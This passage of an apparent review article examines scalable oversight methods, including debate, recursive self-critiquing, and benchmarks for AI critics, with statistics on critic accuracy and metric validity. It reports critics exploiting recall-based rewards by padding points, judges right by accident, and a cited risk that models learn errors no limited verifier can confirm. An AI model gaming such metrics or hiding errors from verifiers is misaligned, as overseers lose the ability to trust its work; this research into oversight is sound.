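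Judges may not have needed to check the mathematics either, because their instructions told them that the critic was right if the answering model conceded a point or fixed it during the debate. In one case, the answering model conceded that it had confused two ways of measuring the size of an operator. GPT-3.5 wrote that this concession showed the critique was valid, but still voted for the answering model. Relying on concessions is also risky because models sometimes give in to mistaken complaints, as Bui's coding agents did.

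A larger gap is that a judge sees only the answers a critic objects to. Of the 1,819 answers in the main comparison, the questioning model accepted 1,201, and those answers won without a vote. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they invented objections to correct ones, whichever models the researchers paired. In 85–100% of the mistaken endorsements, the critic had adopted the answering model's framing of the problem instead of checking it. Similarly, many judges who accepted a wrong answer had run only the tests the other models supplied.

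Marro and colleagues looked for missed errors by comparing 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question. In 4.2% of pairs, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, but no more than 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. This is encouraging, but the comparison would miss any mistake that both answers share.

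They acknowledge that an answer is critique-resilient only relative to particular critics, but see this as an advantage because researchers can retest the same answers with stronger critics. That is a good reply if errors survive only because the critics are weak, but it doesn't address another risk they mention, that a model could learn to make errors that no limited verifier can confirm. They also limit their claims to subjects where errors have witnesses, which excludes many matters of judgement.

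### Critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose critiquing each critique, then critiquing the result in turn. They hypothesize that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that each further level is easier still.

In one study, 32 graduates worked on multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions per task. The study defines a critique as a comparison that also gives an answer. At the first level, a person reads two other people's answers and their reasoning, explains which is right, if either, and chooses an answer. At the second level, a person also reads two first-level critiques before doing the same. The third level adds two second-level critiques.

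People at higher levels see more of other people's work, so we would expect them to do better even if judging critiques were no easier. Wen and colleagues therefore compared each level with a majority vote that took about the same total effort. A second-level critique takes five pieces of work (two answers, two critiques and the final judgement), so they compared it with votes among answers or first-level critiques that took as much work in total.

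| Task | Answering alone | First-level critique | Second-level critique | Best vote with similar effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rises at each level, but most of the rise also appears in the votes. Second-level critiques beat the best vote by two or three questions in mathematics and by at most about one in the other tasks (each question is worth 1.6 percentage points). At the third level, tested on two tasks, accuracy reached 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, also two or three questions ahead of the best vote. All of these leads could easily be due to chance.

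There is better evidence that people did more than count opinions. In mathematics, the second-level judges scored 90.6%, whereas following the majority of the answers and critiques they had read would have given 81.3%. Second-level critiques also took less time than answering alone in every task except mathematics.

Many participants could still answer these questions unaided. For a harder test, the researchers chose questions on which an AI model did better than the participants. Two versions of Qwen2.5, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and critiques, and people made the final judgement.

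| Task and model | Model's own answers | Person alone | Person at first level | Person at second level | Person at third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who did worse than the model on their own usually did better than it after reading its work. This is the most promising result in the study, because it resembles the situation oversight has to deal with. But most of the benefit came from reading two answers. Accuracy fell from the second level to the third in three of the four rows, and this part of the study has no comparison with a vote of similar effort.

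The researchers also removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly, because its outputs would have been too uniform to test the method. People most need help with the questions the model never answers correctly, since every answer they read is wrong.

Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B did all the judging in one experiment. Both models are small and long out of date.

| What the model had to compare | Gemma, first level | Gemma, third level | Qwen, first level | Qwen, third level |
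|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct inputs | 64.3% | 92.8% | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| One correct, one wrong | 42.3% | 51.1% | 55.5% | 52.3% |
| Two wrong inputs | 13.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

When the inputs disagreed, the models chose correctly little more often than chance. When both inputs were wrong, they almost never corrected the error, and Gemma did worse at the third level than at the first. At the extra levels, these models passed errors on instead of correcting them, which bears on the question Leike and colleagues left open.

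Wen and colleagues suggest that people benefit because comparing two judgements is easier than assessing one alone, and because earlier critiques give them something to build on. Another possible reason is that two people seldom make the same mistake, so a third person can look for errors where they disagree. Two critiques by one model are more likely to share an error. Unlike the judge in a typical debate, a judge in this design may reject both sides, but this helps only if the judge can tell that both are wrong.

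They propose training models to identify critical errors instead of adding up earlier judgements, and finding ways to keep the critiques diverse.

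## What critique benchmarks measure and what they miss

Studies so far score critiques by counting flaws, collecting ratings or testing revisions. These scores may not measure the quality people care about, a problem of construct validity that researchers often neglect when they build benchmarks for language models.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and had 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

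The lack of statistics matters because many critique benchmarks are small. If one critic finds the flaw in 60 of 100 answers and another finds it in 65, the 5-point difference has a standard error of almost 7 points (treating the two results as independent).

The review's percentages are approximate because its experts only partly agreed. In the 46 cases where two experts read the same paper, their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. The review also stops at 2024, before most of the critique benchmarks described here were published.

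### An eight-part checklist

Bean and colleagues turn their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks. Its eight parts apply to critiques as follows:

1. Define the quality and measure its parts separately. The 45 scientists did this when they rated correctness, significance and evidence in turn. MetaCritique combines verdicts and reasons in one score.
2. Measure only that quality. A revision test also measures the reviser.
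3. Use representative examples. Planted flaws often fall short here. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models could recover from errors that the researchers inserted into their reasoning. When the models made the errors themselves, they recovered in at most 1.9% of cases.
4. Explain what reused data brings with it. Some of the datasets that RealCritic reuses are multiple-choice, so a model can guess.
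5. Prepare for contamination. The papers and human reviews behind PeerReview Bench are public, so later models may have seen them in training. A hidden set of papers would help.
6. Use statistics to compare critics.
7. Analyse the errors, as Kong and colleagues did for GPT-5.5's judgements of proofs.
8. Justify the link to real use. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, but couldn't afford to test it.

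### Measures that should agree and measures that should not

Evidence of convergent and discriminant validity helps with the last part of the checklist. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. If recall of planted bugs and revision gain both measure how good a critic is, they should rank critics in a similar order. A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't merely track something else, such as skill at the base task.

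A failure of the second kind can easily look like a success of the first, because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the "abilities" that standard statistical models extract from them are often stand-ins for model size.

Suppose two critique benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.8 with model size and otherwise have nothing in common. Their correlation with each other will be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which looks like respectable agreement. The partial correlation removes the effect of size:

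(r_AB − r_AS × r_BS) / √((1 − r_AS²) × (1 − r_BS²))

Here r_AB is the correlation between the two benchmarks, and r_AS and r_BS are their correlations with size. If the benchmarks had a correlation of 0.70, the partial correlation would be only 0.06 / 0.36, or 0.17. Researchers could make the same correction for skill at the base task by having each critic solve the problems as well as criticise the answers.

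### A verdict in place of an explanation

CriticBench scores only verdicts, so it can't detect when a model reaches a correct verdict but gives bad reasons for it. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) measured how often this happens when models choose the better of two answers and explain why. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with written reasons, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically as a judge, chose correctly about equally often (74.1% and 74.7%). But 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that missed the point of the reference explanation, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

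The difference showed up when the researchers used each judge to train the same chatbot. The chatbot kept improving with Qwen3-14B as its judge and got worse with RRM-32B. Training a judge only on verdicts can also widen the gap between the accuracy of its verdicts and the quality of its reasons. This training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct choices with poor reasons to 46.9%.

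Lai and colleagues report that judges' verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the chatbots trained using those judges. A score that requires both a correct verdict and the right reasons had a correlation of 0.95. However, most of this gap comes from one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six judges, the published results give correlations of 0.81 for verdict accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. The corresponding correlations for these six are 0.66 and 0.81 on one of the study's two other benchmarks, and 0.65 and 0.92 on the other. The stricter score still predicts chatbot quality better, but six judges, all variants of Qwen3, are too few to show by how much.

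*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge being right by accident. A user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips with a "count limit" of 100, which the human experts read as 100 characters. The experts preferred the second of two responses, partly because the first exceeded the limit and left out the product's name. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second response and gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but gave none of their reasons, instead citing the response's heading, "Under 100 Characters", and its use of emoji. Across the benchmark, the two models had similar verdict accuracy, but o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the human reasons.

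Reviewers in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* called 30–75% of a weak judge's correct rejections "lucky", because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

Good verdicts sometimes come with good reasons. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) audited two judges that gave good verdicts, GPT-4o and QwQ, and rated up to 98% of their explanations as high-quality. On some tasks, the quality of the verdicts may therefore be an adequate proxy for the quality of the explanations, but someone has to read a sample of the explanations to find out.

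### Test sets in which every answer is flawed

If every answer in a test is wrong, a critic can get a perfect verdict score by calling every answer wrong. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) tested models on scientific claims that were all false. With a short prompt and the full text of the cited study, GPT-5 labelled 32.5% of the claims incorrect. A more detailed prompt raised this to 74.6%. The detailed prompt may have made GPT-5 better at comparing claims with evidence, or only more likely to label any claim incorrect. It's impossible to tell which from the verdicts, because the test included no true claims.

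*Beyond Verdicts* also scores the models' reasoning, so a model gains less by always reporting a flaw. The simplest way to fix the same problem in verdict scores is to include answers without flaws, as FindTheFlaws does.

### Reference lists that punish valid new points

A critic can also lose marks for identifying a real error that the benchmark doesn't list. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a model checks whether a judge's explanation identifies the error that the researchers planted in an answer. The model is instructed to give no credit if the explanation identifies a different error, even a real one.

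Lists taken from human reviews have the same problem. In the study with 45 scientists, most of the points that only machines raised were correct.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that two people can have different valid reasons for preferring an answer. They consider this a minor problem in practice because the strongest models rarely failed their test, which suggests that good judges converge on the same reasons. But Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. On one benchmark where it wrote the explanations from the preference labels alone, its reasons failed to match for only 1.6% of its correct choices, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 and 8.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both in reasoning mode. Gemini may have reasoned better, or its reasons may have passed more often because they were written in the same style as the references.

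In *Beyond Verdicts*, an explanation that differs from the experts' reasoning can still earn credit if the evidence supports it and it is sufficient to refute the claim. This is fairer, but someone then has to judge whether an unfamiliar argument is sound, which a reference list was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Scores that rise with the number of points

Allowing more points per review raised GPT-5.4's score on PeerReview Bench considerably. The effect is strongest when a benchmark measures only recall. Suppose each point in a critique has an 8% chance of identifying the one planted flaw. A critic that makes 5 points finds the flaw 34% of the time (1 − 0.92⁵), and one that makes 50 finds it 98% of the time, even though its points are no better.

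A measure that works well for grading critiques can be a poor reward for training critics. When Wang and colleagues compared ways of grading 49 critiques, recall of all the points in a human critique agreed best with their own labels, at 94%. They chose F1 as the training reward instead, because critics trained on recall tend to exploit it. They also instruct the grader to give a score of zero to any critique that repeats a point.

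Wang, Liu and colleagues limit padding in two other ways. Every model must give a list of the same length, for example five reasons, and each reason can match only one of the human reasons. Without the second rule, a single broad complaint that a response ignores the instructions could match separate human reasons about a missing product name, the wrong format and excessive length. But some human lists contain seven reasons, so a model limited to five can recover at most 71% of them.

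### Critics that solve the problem themselves

A model can do well on RealCritic by solving each problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which every solution was wrong. LLaMA-3.1-70B corrected 85.3% of them on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, but only 18.4% on the much harder Minerva Math. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop. The three models' average scores differed by only 4 points, so the difficulty of the problems affected the results far more than the choice of critic.

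Yet the three models' order on the all-wrong test (41.5%, 39.7% and 37.5%) was the reverse of their order when solving problems directly. In RealCritic's main test with other models' solutions, the rank correlation between solving and criticising was 0.49 across the six models. It would be 0.77 if o1-mini, whose direct score may be too low, were the best solver. Six models are too few to tell from either figure how far the benchmark measures a skill separate from solving.

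Giving the critic a correct solution reduces the influence of its own solving ability. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) does this to generate training data, because models struggle to criticise solutions to problems they can barely solve themselves. A benchmark that did the same would test whether a critic can explain where a solution goes wrong when given a correct one. But it would not resemble the situations in which people most need a critic, when nobody has a correct solution.

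### Two measures of the same critics

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored critic models against human critiques and by the revisions that followed. The critics compare two answers and judge which is better. During training, a second model, trained on 12,000 human critiques, lists the points a good critique should cover, and the critic is rewarded for covering them.

For the first measure, GPT-5.5 splits a critique into claims and matches them one to one with the points in a human critique:

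F1 = 2 × matches / (claims in the critique + points in the human critique)

The researchers counted only cases in which all seven critics had chosen the better answer, so more accurate verdicts couldn't raise a critic's score. This is a useful check on discriminant validity. The EnGRICH critic came first, but it scored only 18.2% with the smaller of its two base models. That is about one match between a critique with eight claims and a human critique with four points.

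For the revision test, another model wrote eight answers to each question. Each critic picked two of them and wrote a critique of the pair, which the first model then used to produce a final version. The EnGRICH critic also led the three other critics in this test, on mathematics, code and general requests, so it came first on both measures.

This is encouraging evidence of convergent validity, but the revision test doesn't isolate the critique. It compares the final version with a single answer the model wrote directly, so a critic's score also depends on how well it picks answers out of eight. An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much this can matter. It compared a critic trained with human critiques to one trained on verdicts alone, with the first critic picking the two answers to be edited in both cases. The table gives the share of 164 programming problems solved.

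| Final program | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The model's direct answer | 77.1% |
| Best of eight answers, as picked by the first critic | 86.0% |
| Two picked answers, edited with the first critic's critique | 87.2% |
| The same two answers, edited with the second critic's critique | 82.3% |

Picking accounts for most of the improvement over direct answers. The critiques mattered too, because the first critic's led to eight more solved problems than the second's when the editor worked from the same answers. But the editor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much stronger than the model that wrote the programs and could probably repair many of them without help. Having it edit the same two answers without a critique would have measured the revision gain.

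The EnGRICH critic learned from critiques in HelpSteer3, the same collection that supplied the human critiques in the test. Its reference-based score may therefore partly reflect having learned what those annotators tend to mention. The revision test doesn't share this weakness, so the agreement between the two measures is more informative.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of their training method one at a time. With both base models, the version trained without a reward for good reasons came last of five on F1, the score for reasons. Its verdict accuracy, averaged over seven benchmarks, ranked third with one base model and fourth with the other. So F1 measures something that verdict accuracy doesn't.

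Other pairs of measures also disagree. Yu and colleagues found that training critics to score well with a model judge led to almost no improvement in the revised answers. Two ways of scoring the same revisions can also favour different critics. *CriticGen* (2026) counts how many answers get better after a critique and how many get worse. Among the existing models it tested, Ministral-3-14B improved the most answers (73.8%). Qwen2.5-32B left the most undamaged (95.7%), but a critic that never asked for a change could score 100% on that measure.

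### Choosing a measure

When developers train or select critics for a high score, they tend to get whatever raises that score most easily. This is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, argues that benchmarks and the rewards used to train models share this problem.

Hiding who wrote a critique doesn't always protect ratings from bias. Cooper and colleagues hid each critique's source from raters, but report that it was often obvious when a language model had written one.

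The table lists the main measures, with verdict accuracy and uptake included because developers often rely on them.

| Measure | What it captures | How a high score can mislead | Use it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy | Whether the critic can tell flawed answers from sound ones | The critic guesses, or rejects everything when most answers are flawed | Filtering answers automatically |
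| Helpfulness rating | What readers value, including clarity and importance | The critique is long, confident or flattering | Critiques for people who can check them |
| Recall of reference flaws | Whether the critic finds known problems | The critic lists many points or makes vague ones | Work in which a missed flaw is costly |
| Precision | How many of the points are valid | The critic makes a few safe points, or true but trivial ones | Reviews for busy readers |
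| Comparison with human experts | Whether the critic matches or adds to existing reviewers | The experts are weak or hurried | Deciding how to divide work between people and models |
| Model judge's score | A cheap estimate of what a human grader would say | The critic imitates the judge's style or exploits its blind spots | Comparing many versions during development |
| Revision gain | Whether the critique leads to a better answer | The critic supplies the answer and the reviser copies it | Automatic revision |
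| Uptake | Whether people act on the comments | The critic suggests small, easy changes | Monitoring a tool in daily use |
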